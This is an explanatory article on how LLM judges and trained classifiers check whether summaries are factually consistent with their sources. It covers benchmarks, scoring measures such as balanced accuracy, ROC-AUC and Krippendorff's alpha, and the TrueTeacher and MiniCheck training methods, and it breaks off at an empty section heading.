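# LLM judges and trained classifiers as checks on the factual consistency of summaries

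## What is factual consistency, and how is a checker of it scored?

A summary is factually consistent if its source document supports every statement in it. Large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce more of it, now write summaries of news articles, meetings and search results. These summaries usually read well, but some contain statements that the document does not support, such as a wrong name or a figure that appears nowhere in the original. A checker is any automatic system that decides whether the source document supports a text. Developers use checkers to compare summarising systems, hold back bad outputs and clean training data, because checking by hand requires reading the whole document.

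### Consistency and truth

A true sentence can still be inconsistent with the article it summarizes. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from the BBC. An article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won a vote to stand for mayor of London, and the journalist's own one-sentence summary placed the election in 2016. The year is correct, but the article never mentions it, so on a strict reading the summary is inconsistent. A false summary can also be consistent, for example if it repeats a death toll that the article misstates.

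*TRUE* (2022), which compared twelve checkers, adopts the strict reading and counts only the information in the source, on the ground that truth "in the world" depends on the knowledge and beliefs of whoever decides. In *TofuEval* (2024), Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues gave their annotators a practical version of the same rule, under which a sentence is consistent if the document states or implies it. Because "implies" allows paraphrase and inference, a checker cannot simply look for matching words, and careful readers disagree about some sentences.

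Some researchers prefer a looser rule. Maynez and colleagues themselves argued for tolerating additions that are true and improve the summary, such as a sports reporter's background on the game. In their sample, 76.9% of the journalists' summaries contained something the article did not support. In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) found that much of the unsupported content in machine-written summaries was true and could give readers useful background.

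The case for strictness rests partly on error rates. When Maynez and colleagues had people look up the details that summarisers had added in 2020, over 90% were wrong. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) labels true but unmentioned details as errors for a similar reason, which is that LLMs often get detailed facts wrong and their knowledge goes out of date. It also tags these details so that a more lenient user can accept them. This argument probably weakens as models improve. Even in 2020, 6.6% of additions were true for a summariser first trained on a large body of general text, compared with 2.2% for an older kind. The other argument for strictness, which does not depend on the model, is that a checker given only the document and the summary has nothing it can use to test whether an added detail is true.

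A summary can also be consistent without being good. A sentence copied from the start of an article is perfectly consistent with the article. A summary that leaves out the main point can be consistent too, so Tang and colleagues scored completeness and relevance separately in TofuEval.

### Contradictions, additions and the link to inference

A summary can be factually inconsistent with its source by contradicting it or by adding to it. In a contradiction reported by Niu and colleagues, an answer gave 20 to 32 weeks of pregnancy as the best time for ultrasound pictures, when the source gave 24 to 30. Saying that a restaurant takes credit cards would be an addition if the source had nothing about payment. Additions were far more common than contradictions in Niu and colleagues' collection. Maynez and colleagues use a slightly different distinction, between errors that garble material from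 the source ("former London mayor Sadiq Khan", when the article has Khan only as a candidate) and errors that bring in outside material. Researchers have since split both groups into many finer types. These distinctions don't affect a yes-or-no verdict, because either kind of error makes a claim unsupported.

This way of sorting errors resembles an older task, natural language inference (NLI), which is to decide whether one text (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. If the document is the premise and the summary is the hypothesis, these three answers correspond to supported, contradicted and added, respectively. Large NLI datasets already existed, as did models that came close to human performance on them, so researchers tried those models on summaries.

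The first attempts to check summaries with NLI models, including *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness* (Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019), went badly. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) report in *SummaC* that picking summaries by their NLI scores could even increase the number of errors, and that off-the-shelf NLI models reached 52% accuracy at telling consistent summaries from inconsistent ones, where guessing gives 50%. More encouragingly, Maynez and colleagues found that an entailment score correlated better with human judgements of support (rank correlation 0.43) than the usual measures of word overlap did (0.20 at best).

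Laban and colleagues attributed much of the trouble to length. NLI datasets consist mostly of pairs of single sentences, while a news article may have fifty. In their example, an NLI model given a whole document and a three-sentence summary put the probability of entailment at 0.91, although nothing in the document supported the third sentence. They then compared each summary sentence with each document sentence and kept the best score for each summary sentence. The first two sentences scored 0.98 and 0.99, and the unsupported third scored 0.04. With one NLI model, this change alone raised balanced accuracy (defined below; guessing scores 50%) from 56.4% to 70.3%.

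After splitting, the scores for the pieces still have to be combined. The average of those three scores is 0.67, which would still pass a cut-off of 0.5. *TRUE* suggests taking the lowest score instead, though this rejects more good texts. Besides the mismatch in length, NLI datasets lack the kinds of entailment that arise when a summary rewords and condenses a long text, as Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues (2023) point out in *TrueTeacher*. Researchers later created training data to try to fill that gap.

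### The two kinds of checker

A trained classifier is a model fine-tuned (trained further) for this one task. It takes a document and a claim and outputs a label or a score between 0 and 1. It needs many labelled examples, and human labels are expensive, so developers generate the examples automatically. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, used rules to alter sentences from source documents. Gekhman and colleagues had a very large model label about 1.4 million document-summary pairs, then trained a model one-fiftieth its size on those labels. *MiniCheck* (2024) used an LLM to write both documents and claims, with deliberate gaps in the support for the claims.

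An LLM judge is a general-purpose LLM that has not been trained specifically for this task. A developer writes a prompt that contains instructions, the document and the summary, and asks for a verdict. The prompt therefore sets the definition of consistency, which can differ from the strict one. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) listed five kinds of inconsistency for its judges, then asked them for a single digit, 0 for consistent and 1 for inconsistent. One item on the list was the omission of key points, which is not an inconsistency under the strict definition. A judge that follows such a prompt faithfully will sometimes disagree with the human labels only because the definitions differ.

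LLM judges and trained classifiers can both check a whole summary, one sentence, or a single fact within a sentence. The choice affects the error rate considerably, because one inconsistent sentence makes the whole summary count as inconsistent. In Tang and colleagues' TofuEval, GPT-3.5-Turbo made errors in 8.8% of its sentences on the main topics of broadcast interviews, and in 22.2% of its summaries.

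### The benchmarks

Six collections of human-labelled texts recur in comparisons of checkers.

- SummaC, from Laban and colleagues, joins six datasets of news summaries and gives each summary one label, consistent or inconsistent.
- *TRUE* joins eleven datasets. Five hold summaries, and the rest hold dialogue replies, claims for fact-checking and paraphrases. The main results for TrueTeacher cover only the five.
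- AggreFact, from Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, joins nine datasets of summaries of CNN/DailyMail and BBC articles, and sorts them by the age of the system that wrote them.
- RAGTruth, from Niu and colleagues, holds nearly 18,000 LLM responses with the faulty words marked. They are answers to questions, descriptions of businesses and news summaries.
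- TofuEval, from Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, holds 1,479 LLM summaries of interviews and city council meetings, each on a given topic, with a linguist's label for every sentence.
- LLM-AggreFact began as ten datasets in *MiniCheck*, and its public leaderboard, LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, added RAGTruth as the eleventh. Four of the first ten hold summaries. The others hold answers to queries and claims from Wikipedia, so an average over the whole is only partly a result about summaries.

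A checker's score can depend on the age of the summaries it is tested on. On CNN/DailyMail articles, Tang, Goyal and colleagues found that checkers scored about ten points lower in balanced accuracy on summaries from the newest systems in the study, whose errors were less obvious, than on those from the oldest. On BBC articles the pattern was mixed. None of the six collections includes texts from models later than 2024, so scores on them may well overstate how accurately a checker would judge today's summaries.

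### Scoring a checker

Suppose people have labelled 100 summaries, 90 as consistent and 10 as inconsistent. Checkers A and B label the same 100. The third column shows a checker that accepts every summary.

| | A | B | Accept all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent summaries accepted (of 90) | 88 | 76 | 90 |
| Inconsistent summaries rejected (of 10) | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 91% | 84% | 90% |
| True-positive rate | 97.8% | 84.4% | 100% |
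| True-negative rate | 30% | 80% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 63.9% | 82.2% | 50% |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. The true-positive rate is the share of supported claims that the checker accepts, and the true-negative rate is the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two:

balanced accuracy = ½ × [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)]

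TP is the number of supported claims that the checker accepts, and FN is the number of supported claims it rejects. TN is the number of unsupported claims it rejects, and FP is the number of unsupported claims it accepts. Some studies treat unsupported claims as the positive case, which swaps the two rates but doesn't change their mean.

A has the higher accuracy, although it misses seven of the ten errors, because most of the summaries in the sample are consistent. A judges 12 more of the consistent summaries correctly than B does and 5 fewer of the inconsistent ones, so it comes out 7 ahead. With 90 consistent summaries and 10 inconsistent ones, one percentage point on the true-positive rate changes accuracy as much as nine points on the true-negative rate, and a checker that accepts everything scores 90%. Accuracy scores also aren't comparable across datasets with different mixes. The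 share of consistent summaries in SummaC's datasets ranges from about 6% to 91%, so Laban and colleagues chose balanced accuracy, on which accepting everything scores 50% whatever the mix.

In this sample, balanced accuracy treats one missed error as being as bad as nine false alarms. Whether that weighting is right depends on how the results are used. B rejects 14 good summaries along with 8 bad ones, and 2 of the 78 it passes are bad (2.6%). A passes 95, of which 7 are bad (7.4%). Someone who publishes summaries of medical records will want B, but someone who has to reread every rejected summary by hand, and for whom a missed error does little harm, might reasonably prefer A.

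Most trained classifiers produce a score and accept a summary if the score is above a threshold, so A and B could even be the same model, with a lower threshold for A. *MiniCheck* fixes the threshold at the midpoint of the score range, usually 0.5, for every dataset, because a user with new documents has no labels to tune it on. Laban and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each dataset. Tang, Goyal and colleagues tried both separate thresholds and a single one. They found that every checker's best threshold was higher for CNN/DailyMail summaries than for BBC summaries, so a single threshold is a compromise. On the newest CNN/DailyMail summaries, switching from separate thresholds to a single one lowered one checker's balanced accuracy from 70.3% to 61.0% and raised another's from 63.7% to 70.2%. The rise suggests that the tuning is noisy. Two balanced accuracies are comparable only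 if their thresholds were chosen in the same way.

ROC-AUC avoids the need to choose a threshold. It is the probability that a checker scores a random supported claim higher than a random unsupported one, so 50% is chance and 100% is a perfect ordering. It equals the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate (100% minus the true-negative rate) at every possible threshold. If A and B are two settings of one model, the curve passes through both, and the area under straight lines joining the known points is about 84%. A judge that answers only yes or no gives a single point, and the area then equals its balanced accuracy.

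*TRUE* and Gekhman et al. report ROC-AUC, while LLM-AggreFact uses balanced accuracy, so an 85 on one is not comparable to an 85 on the other. A model can rank consistent claims above inconsistent ones very well, which gives it a high ROC-AUC, and still have low balanced accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 if most of its scores for both kinds of claim fall on the same side of that threshold.

The last measure deals with agreement between raters, who may be people, checkers or one LLM judge on repeated runs. Raw agreement misleads for the same reason that accuracy does. If two raters each use one of two labels 95% of the time, chance alone makes them agree on 90.5% of items, as Haldar and Hockenmaier work out. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

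α = 1 − D_o / D_e

For yes-or-no labels, D_o is the share of items on which the raters differ, and D_e is the share on which they would differ if the same labels were assigned at random. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Checker A differs from the human labels on 9 summaries in 100. Of the 200 labels from A and the humans combined, 92.5% are "consistent", so D_e is 2 × 0.925 × 0.075, or 0.139, and alpha is 0.35. B's alpha is 0.40, and a checker that accepts every summary scores slightly below zero. By convention, 0.8 counts as good agreement. B's alpha is half that, despite its 82.2%.

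## How does TrueTeacher train a classifier on an LLM's labels?

TrueTeacher, which Gekhman and colleagues published in 2023, is a method for generating a classifier's training data. Ordinary summarisation models write summaries of news articles, a very large language model (the teacher) labels each summary as consistent or inconsistent with its article, and a smaller model (the student) trains on those labels. Earlier training data came from NLI datasets and from text that researchers had deliberately altered, and neither had worked well enough.

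### What was wrong with the earlier data

NLI examples had other faults besides being short. In *Falsesum*, Utama, Bambrick and colleagues (2022) trained the same small classifier on several mixtures of data and averaged its scores over four sets of human-labelled summaries. Training on MNLI alone, a standard NLI dataset of sentence pairs, gave an average of 51.4, about the same as guessing. Adding 100,000 examples from Adversarial NLI (ANLI), whose premises run to several sentences and whose human writers tried to fool the best models of the day, raised the average only to 53.2.

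Examples that imitate bad summaries helped more. Kryściński and colleagues made inconsistent examples for FactCC by applying rules to sentences from articles. The rules swap a name, number or pronoun for another, or add or remove a "not". In one example, a $12.6 million lien on a house becomes $3.45 million. The consistent examples are the original sentences and paraphrases made by translating them into another language and back. Trained on about a million of these examples, a classifier reached 74.2% balanced accuracy on real summary sentences, compared with 51.5% for the same model trained on MNLI. Most of the remaining mistakes involved summaries that violate common sense. People spot these errors easily, but they are hard to produce by rule.

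Three later methods start from human-written summaries.

- Yin, Radev and Xiong (2021), in *DocNLI*, masked eight words and had a language model fill the gaps, or exchanged five names, dates or numbers, or replaced a whole sentence with generated text.
- Balachandran, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2022), in *Correcting Diverse Factual Errors in Abstractive Summarization*, wanted examples for a system that corrects summaries. Their method, FactEdit, removes a phrase, has a model propose replacements and uses one ranked between fifth and fifteenth. The theory is that the top candidates are usually true and the lower ones plausible but false.
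- Falsesum, from Utama and colleagues, trains a model to fill blanks in a summary from a shuffled list of phrases. It then takes the correct phrases off the list, so that the model has to use a wrong phrase from the article or make something up.

Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, had already noted that methods of this kind assume that the alterations produce useful errors and that the original human summaries are correct. The second assumption looks weak for BBC articles, because Maynez and colleagues found so much unsupported material in the journalists' own summaries.

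Gekhman and colleagues illustrate the problem with the first assumption using a randomly chosen CNN article. In the article, a Los Angeles fire crew was responding to a report of flooding on a Tuesday morning when a water-logged sinkhole nearly swallowed their 22-ton firetruck. Two firefighters climbed out through the windows, and crews worked for hours to free the truck. Each method had to produce an inconsistent summary of the article.

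In FactEdit's version, firefighters "were responding rescue when incident happened", which is bad grammar but not a factual error. In Falsesum's, the truck is "nearly swallowed by water", which is a reasonable description for a water-logged sinkhole. DocNLI wrongly moved the accident to Tuesday night, but its three other changes, such as replacing a flooding call with an "emergency call", introduced no factual errors. FactCC's rules duplicated several words and changed the firetruck to a "fire engine". Gekhman and colleagues count that last change as a factual error, though many readers would call it a synonym. So at least two of the four methods would have labelled a consistent summary "inconsistent" in the training data. The TrueTeacher example, written by an ordinary summariser, credits a single firefighter with the rescue and adds that the episode caused "extensive flooding". Summarisers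 really do make both kinds of error.

One article doesn't establish a rate, and these methods did better in larger checks. Utama and colleagues read 200 of Falsesum's altered summaries and found that 86% were inconsistent where the model was supposed to distort material from the article, and 81% where it was supposed to invent material. Balachandran and colleagues found real errors in over 90% of 500 examples. Yin and colleagues found them in all 200 they read, which they attributed to how much of each summary they had changed. However, each team was checking its own data.

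Heavy alteration also leaves traces in the text. Utama and colleagues trained classifiers on the summaries without the articles, so the only clue to the label was how the summary read. The best of them picked the right label 82.2% of the time on FactCC, 78.5% on DocNLI and 69.4% on Falsesum, while always choosing the more common label would have been right 50% to 54% of the time. A classifier trained on such data can therefore do fairly well by detecting alterations, which doesn't help it judge a fluent summary that nobody has altered.

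### How TrueTeacher makes its examples

TrueTeacher collects errors that summarisers make instead of inventing them. Gekhman and colleagues began with T5, a family of Google language models, in five sizes. The largest, T5-11B, has 11 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts during training. They trained all five on XSum, a dataset of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, to write summaries of their own. They chose XSum because its summaries reword the article heavily, and they wanted summaries that don't just copy. The choice probably also produced more errors. Balachandran and colleagues put the share of factual summaries at about 20% for systems working on XSum and about 70% for those working on CNN/DailyMail.

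All five models then summarised the articles in the CNN/DailyMail training set. The method does not use the human-written summaries of those articles, so it works on any collection of documents.

Gekhman and colleagues labelled the summaries with FLAN-PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. Its training in following instructions had included NLI tasks, so they worded the prompt as one. They gave the article as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis, asked "Can the hypothesis be inferred from the premise?" and required a yes or a no. The prompt contained no worked examples (zero-shot prompting). With this prompt, the model was 93.6% accurate on 1,431 human-labelled summaries. Adding two worked examples gave 93.2%, and asking for step-by-step reasoning gave 93.8%, so they kept the simplest version. They discarded the few cases where the model replied that it was impossible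 to say.

The result was nearly 1.4 million labelled examples.

| Summariser | Labelled consistent | Labelled inconsistent | Share inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-11B | 233,815 | 39,423 | 14% |
| T5-3B | 229,097 | 45,662 | 17% |
| T5-large | 195,681 | 81,986 | 30% |
| T5-base | 161,177 | 118,480 | 42% |
| T5-small | 88,129 | 190,012 | 68% |
| Total | 907,899 | 475,563 | 34% |

The two smallest summarisers supplied 65% of the inconsistent examples. Gekhman and colleagues deliberately mixed model sizes to get a variety of errors, but weak models made most of the errors in the data, and these are probably easier to spot than the errors of strong models. This may partly explain why the student later did much worse on LLM summaries than on summaries from older systems. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) report that its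 balanced accuracy was 61.6% and 57.4% on two sets of LLM summaries, against 77.6% on the older systems' summaries.

The student was another copy of T5-11B. Gekhman and colleagues trained it on all 475,563 inconsistent examples, an equal number of randomly drawn consistent ones, and ANLI. It learned to output "1" for a consistent summary and "0" for an inconsistent one, and its score is the probability it assigns to "1". Their model card restricts the student to English and to non-commercial research.

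The student learned from both machine labels and ANLI, a dataset that people wrote and labelled. Gekhman and colleagues also used the 1,431 human-labelled summaries to choose which saved version of the student to keep.

### The results in 2023

The comparison below uses the five summary datasets in *TRUE*. The scores are ROC-AUC, which measures how well each model ranks consistent summaries above inconsistent ones. The baseline, a T5-11B trained only on ANLI, was already a strong checker because of its size.

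| Test set | Source of articles | T5-11B, ANLI only | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | BBC | 77.9 | 76.0 | 78.1 |
| QAGS-X | BBC | 83.8 | 88.1 | 89.4 |
| FRANK | both | 89.4 | 91.4 | 93.6 |
| SummEval | CNN/DailyMail | 80.5 | 83.7 | 88.5 |
| QAGS-C | CNN/DailyMail | 82.1 | 85.2 | 89.4 |
| Average | | 82.7 | 84.9 | 87.8 |

(For the baseline's scores on FRANK and QAGS-C, the table follows *TRUE*, where they first appeared. Gekhman and colleagues printed them the wrong way round, which makes no difference to the average.)

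The new data raised the average by 5.1 points without making the model larger. The student scored higher on all five sets than its teacher, which is about fifty times its size. It also beat the previous best result, 84.8, which came from averaging three checkers. But on MNBM, the BBC summaries that Maynez and colleagues labelled, the student gained only 0.2 points over the baseline.

To find out whether the method or merely the quantity of data was responsible, Gekhman and colleagues gave TrueTeacher and each of its four predecessors the same budget of 100,000 examples, half of them consistent, all based on CNN/DailyMail articles. They trained a T5-11B on each set, with and without ANLI. Test summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles then counted as in-domain and test summaries of BBC articles as out-of-domain. These are the scores with ANLI included:

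| Training data | In-domain | Out-of-domain | Average on *TRUE* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI only | 81.1 | 85.0 | 82.0 |
| + FactEdit | 83.0 | 74.0 | 78.4 |
| + DocNLI | 80.6 | 82.0 | 80.0 |
| + FactCC | 84.2 | 81.3 | 82.4 |
| + Falsesum | 87.8 | 75.4 | 80.8 |
| + TrueTeacher | 87.9 | 86.0 | 86.4 |

Falsesum did as well as TrueTeacher in-domain, but on BBC articles it scored nearly ten points below the baseline. All four older methods lowered the out-of-domain score, while TrueTeacher raised it slightly. TrueTeacher's data also helped small models a good deal. T5-base, trained on ANLI and 100,000 TrueTeacher examples, scored 81.9, about the same as the far larger T5-11B trained on ANLI alone.

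Gekhman and colleagues credit this robustness to the variety in machine-written summaries. Another possible reason is that the test summaries resemble the training summaries, which would make the out-of-domain result less impressive. TrueTeacher's summarisers were trained on XSum, and most of the BBC test summaries come from systems that were also trained on XSum. The student had therefore already seen this style of summary, and probably this style of error, although the articles were new to it. The four other methods did not have this advantage. A test on summaries in a third style would have distinguished between the two explanations.

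### Labels or summaries?

TrueTeacher differs from Falsesum in the source of both its summaries and its labels. Gekhman and colleagues changed one at a time, again with 100,000 examples plus ANLI. Falsesum with its own labels averaged 80.8. When FLAN-PaLM relabelled the same altered summaries, the average rose to 85.3. They then kept TrueTeacher's machine-written summaries but randomly corrupted some of the labels to roughly match Falsesum's label quality, and the average was 85.5. The same summaries with uncorrupted labels averaged 86.4.

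Either improvement alone therefore brought most of the benefit. Someone who already had a set of altered summaries could have gained most of it by having an LLM relabel them.

The second test is rougher than the first. Gekhman and colleagues took Falsesum's label accuracy to be 83.5%, the mean of the 86% and 81% that Utama and colleagues reported, but those figures cover only the altered summaries. The other half of Falsesum consists of human-written summaries labelled consistent. If at least 97% of those labels are right, Falsesum's overall label accuracy is above 90%. TrueTeacher's labels, after random flipping, would then have been less accurate than Falsesum's, and the test would understate the benefit of using real summaries. On the other hand, random errors probably mislead a classifier less than errors that follow a pattern, as Falsesum's do, so the test could also overstate that benefit.

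The source of the summaries may matter partly because it affects how much they copy from the article. Gekhman and colleagues scored each dataset on how much of a summary is copied and how long the copied passages are. DocNLI scored 15.2 and FactCC 7.9, while Falsesum, FactEdit and TrueTeacher scored between 2 and 3, with TrueTeacher the lowest at 2.15. Utama and colleagues tested a FactCC-trained classifier on summaries that copy heavily, and it accepted nearly all of them, including the wrong ones, apparently because it had learned to treat shared wording as support.

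### Other languages

Falsesum and FactEdit both rely on software that picks out who did what in a sentence, and good versions exist for only a few languages. TrueTeacher instead needs a multilingual summariser and a multilingual teacher. Gekhman and colleagues generated 100,000 examples, a quarter each in English, French, Spanish and German, and added them to the NLI data used to train a multilingual T5. On human-labelled summaries in 45 languages, scores improved in 35 languages, and the ROC-AUC over all the summaries rose from 71.6 to 75.3. Adding the same number of examples in English alone improved scores in 32 languages and raised the ROC-AUC to 73.8.

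Most of the languages that improved were not among the four in the training data. Igbo, for example, went from 62.2 to 75.7. Russian fell from 88.8 to 81.2, and English barely changed. The test has only 70 summaries per language, so the scores for individual languages are unreliable, and the overall average is better evidence.

### How a student can outscore its teacher

Gekhman and colleagues offer two reasons why the student model outperforms the teacher that labeled its training data. The student does only this one task, while the teacher was trained on many. The student was also trained on relevant text, news articles paired with machine-written summaries. The scores by dataset fit the second reason. The student's lead was 4.2 and 4.8 points on the two sets of summaries from CNN/DailyMail, the source of its training articles, and between 1.3 and 2.2 points on the other datasets.

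A further reason is that a classifier can't learn to reproduce mistakes that follow no pattern in the text. Suppose the teacher wrongly accepts three in ten summaries that have a wrong date, and nothing in the text distinguishes those three from the other seven. The student can't predict which ones the teacher will accept, so the best fit to the labels is to give every summary with a wrong date the same low score. The student then rejects all ten. The experiment with spoiled labels supports this account, since the additional random errors lowered ROC-AUC by less than one point.

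The ANLI examples also helped a little. When trained without them and on only 100,000 TrueTeacher examples, the student averaged 85.2, barely above the teacher's 84.9.

Finally, the comparison measures how well each model ranks summaries. The teacher's score for each summary was the probability it assigned to answering "Yes", and nobody had trained it to rank summaries well by that probability. Part of the student's lead could come from better-ordered scores rather than better verdicts, though this is a guess, because the published comparison doesn't give either model's accuracy at a fixed threshold.

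### The errors in the labels lean one way

None of this helps if the teacher makes the same mistake most of the time, and there is some evidence that it did. Gekhman and colleagues had ten researchers with experience in the field check 100 of the labels, 50 of each kind. They report that 89% were right and take this as a sign of high quality. Their precision and recall figures allow a reconstruction of the full count:

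| | Researcher: consistent | Researcher: inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher: consistent (50) | 40 | 10 |
| Teacher: inconsistent (50) | 1 | 49 |

Ten of the eleven errors are lenient. When the teacher labelled a summary inconsistent, it was almost always right, but one in five of the 50 summaries it labelled consistent were actually inconsistent. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 33%. It is much more certain that the teacher errs towards leniency than how often it does so. Gekhman and colleagues noticed the same leniency in early experiments.

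If the sample is representative, about 95,000 of the student's 475,563 training examples labeled consistent were actually inconsistent, compared with fewer than 10,000 errors among those labeled inconsistent. The 89% figure slightly overstates the teacher's accuracy on the full dataset, because the sample had equal numbers of each label while the full dataset has nearly twice as many consistent labels as inconsistent ones. Weighted to match the full dataset, the teacher's accuracy is about 86%, and it caught only about 72% of the inconsistent summaries.

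Training on many labels averages out the teacher's scattered mistakes, but it could teach the student the frequent ones. Gekhman and colleagues did not test for this, so the rest of this paragraph is inference. If the teacher misses a certain kind of unsupported detail most of the time, the student fits the labels best by giving a high score to every summary with that kind of detail, and it will then accept all of them. Balancing the training data reduces this risk somewhat, because it discarded nearly half of the consistent labels. The teacher then has to miss an error about two times in three, rather than one in two, before the student routinely accepts it. Small errors in otherwise correct summaries are the most likely to be missed that often.

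The student's training may also have made it more lenient, though this too is an inference. Gekhman and colleagues cut each article off at 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) during training, and the CNN/DailyMail training articles average 766 words, according to Yin and colleagues. When the support for a summary was in the missing part, the student was trained on an unsupported claim labeled "consistent". Longer inputs gave comparable results in early experiments, so any effect on the benchmark score was small.

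Gekhman and colleagues tried to remove the bad labels. They prompted the teacher model again on every summary it had labelled consistent, asking whether it was sure, and dropped the summary if the answer was no. This removed 15% of the dataset and, they estimate, made the labels about 5% more accurate. Yet a student model trained on 100,000 of the filtered examples scored 86.0, compared with 86.4 without the filter. They conclude that the original labels were good enough and that the student model can learn from noisy labels.

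That may be right, but ROC-AUC depends only on how the student ranks the summaries, so it is a poor measure of leniency. A filter could have made the student usefully stricter at a threshold of 0.5 without changing the ROC-AUC that Gekhman and colleagues used.

Opitz (2024), in *Schroedinger's Threshold*, showed that this is a practical problem on the same benchmark. For each dataset in *TRUE*, he set the thresholds of eleven checkers using the other datasets, as a user with new documents would have to, and then measured accuracy on the dataset left out. The T5-11B trained on ANLI, which is TrueTeacher's baseline, had the best average ROC-AUC, at 81.5. Its accuracy was 74.0%, and the most accurate checker was one that generates and answers questions. The T5-11B's scores were bunched near 0 and 1, which Opitz suggests makes it harder to find a threshold that carries over to new data. He did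 not test TrueTeacher, but TrueTeacher's student is the same model with more training towards outputs of 0 and 1, so it may well have the same weakness.

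## What trained checkers have followed TrueTeacher?

TrueTeacher's student model takes an article and a whole summary and gives them one score. Other trained checkers differ in how much text they compare at a time and where their training examples come from. Most have far fewer parameters than the student's 11 billion, and the best do far better than it on summaries written by LLMs.

### Sentence grids and chunks

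SummaC is older than TrueTeacher but still a common baseline. It scores every article sentence against every summary sentence, so a fifty-sentence article and a three-sentence summary produce 150 scores. The simpler version, SummaC-ZS, takes the best score for each summary sentence and averages them. SummaC-Conv uses a small trained layer to turn the full distribution of scores for each summary sentence into one number.

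SummaC-Conv's trained layer makes its threshold harder to choose. *MiniCheck* reports that with a threshold tuned for each dataset in LLM-AggreFact, SummaC-Conv had a higher balanced accuracy than SummaC-ZS, 71.3% against 70.4%. With one fixed threshold, SummaC-Conv fell to 62.1% and SummaC-ZS only to 67.9%. A more basic limit of both versions is that the NLI model compares a claim with one document sentence at a time, so a claim that needs two sentences of evidence can score badly against each of them.

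AlignScore, which Zha and colleagues published in 2023, compares each summary sentence with a longer chunk of the document. They trained its 355-million-parameter model on 4.7 million examples from several tasks, all recast as judging whether the first text supports the second. For instance, a question and its answer become a statement that the passage should support. AlignScore reached 70.4% on LLM-AggreFact at the fixed threshold. Splitting a document into chunks still separates some related evidence, though less often than splitting it into single sentences.

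Vectara, a company that sells search and question-answering software, makes the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM). The first open version, from 2023, has 184 million parameters. Version 2.0 added support for longer inputs and more languages, and the later open version, HHEM-2.1-open, has only 110 million parameters. Tamber and colleagues, several of whom work at Vectara, say its training details are confidential, except that the data included RAGTruth's training set, so its scores on RAGTruth don't measure how well it handles unfamiliar material.

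### How MiniCheck builds its examples

A summary sentence can contain several facts, and the evidence for one fact can be spread over several sentences of the source. *MiniCheck* illustrates both difficulties with a broadcast interview about airlines. An LLM's summary said that some airlines regard weather and labour problems as beyond their control, "but experts disagree". The guest disagreed about labour but said that he understood about the weather. The source therefore supports three of the four facts in the sentence, and a checker has to combine the remarks of two speakers to see that it doesn't support the fourth, that experts disagree about the weather.

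MiniCheck used GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to help write training examples with these difficulties. Its claim-to-document method starts from a claim written by a person, such as "Ruiz, a chemist, won the prize in 2011" (an invented example).

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into single facts: Ruiz is a chemist, and Ruiz won the prize in 2011.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. For the date, they might be "Ruiz won the prize a year after moving to Lyon" and "Ruiz moved to Lyon in 2010".
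3. GPT-4 writes a passage that conveys all these sentences in its own words without drawing the conclusion. The passage and the claim form a supported example.
4. GPT-4 writes another passage with one sentence left out, say the one about 2010. If GPT-4 then judges that the remaining sentence and the other facts don't establish the date, the new passage and the same claim form an unsupported example.
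5. Claims made from some of the facts give further examples. The passage without the 2010 sentence still supports "Ruiz is a chemist", but it doesn't support "Ruiz won the prize in 2011".

The same claim can therefore have either label, depending on the passage. This makes it harder for a model to guess the label from the claim's wording alone, as Utama and colleagues' classifiers could on older training data.

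The document-to-claim method uses real documents because GPT-4's passages may not resemble the texts a checker will be used on. It splits a document into three parts, and GPT-4 summarises each part in one sentence. The method then deletes one sentence at a time from each part and checks which facts in its summary are still supported. It also checks each summary sentence against the other two parts, which may support some of the same facts in different words.

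The two methods supplied 7,000 examples each. The developers added 21,000 examples from ANLI, chosen because earlier models had got them wrong, and trained the 770-million-parameter Flan-T5-Large on all 35,000. By comparison, TrueTeacher's student model trained on about 950,000 machine-labelled summaries as well as ANLI.

The labels are far from perfect. Three of the developers labelled 80 of the synthetic examples without seeing the automatic labels, then settled their disagreements. The automatic labels matched the settled labels on 80% of the claim-to-document examples and 78% of the others. The individual developers matched the settled labels on 85% and 88% respectively, so some examples were debatable. In one, the passage mentioned a couple living in Spean Bridge after their marriage, and the claim was that they had married there.

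Even if noisy, the 14,000 synthetic examples raised MiniCheck's score on the original ten datasets of LLM-AggreFact from 59.9% to 74.7%. Removing only the claim-to-document examples lowered the score by 2.0 points, and removing only the document-to-claim examples lowered it by 3.2, so either kind alone brought most of the benefit. Training AlignScore's model on the synthetic examples also raised its score, from 70.4% to 72.7%, even though it had already been trained on millions of other examples.

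MiniCheck became well known for a 2024 result that nearly matched GPT-4's score of 75.3%. On the four datasets of summaries, MiniCheck averaged 73.8% and GPT-4 averaged 73.6%. Checking all of the claims, about 13,000, cost $0.24 in rented computing time with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4, more than 400 times as much.

The developers also tried splitting each sentence into single facts and accepting the sentence only if every fact passed. This lowered MiniCheck's score to 73.3%, barely changed GPT-4's, and made checking two to four times as costly. A checker trained on claims with several facts apparently doesn't need the extra step, at least for single sentences.

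### Larger models and LLM summaries

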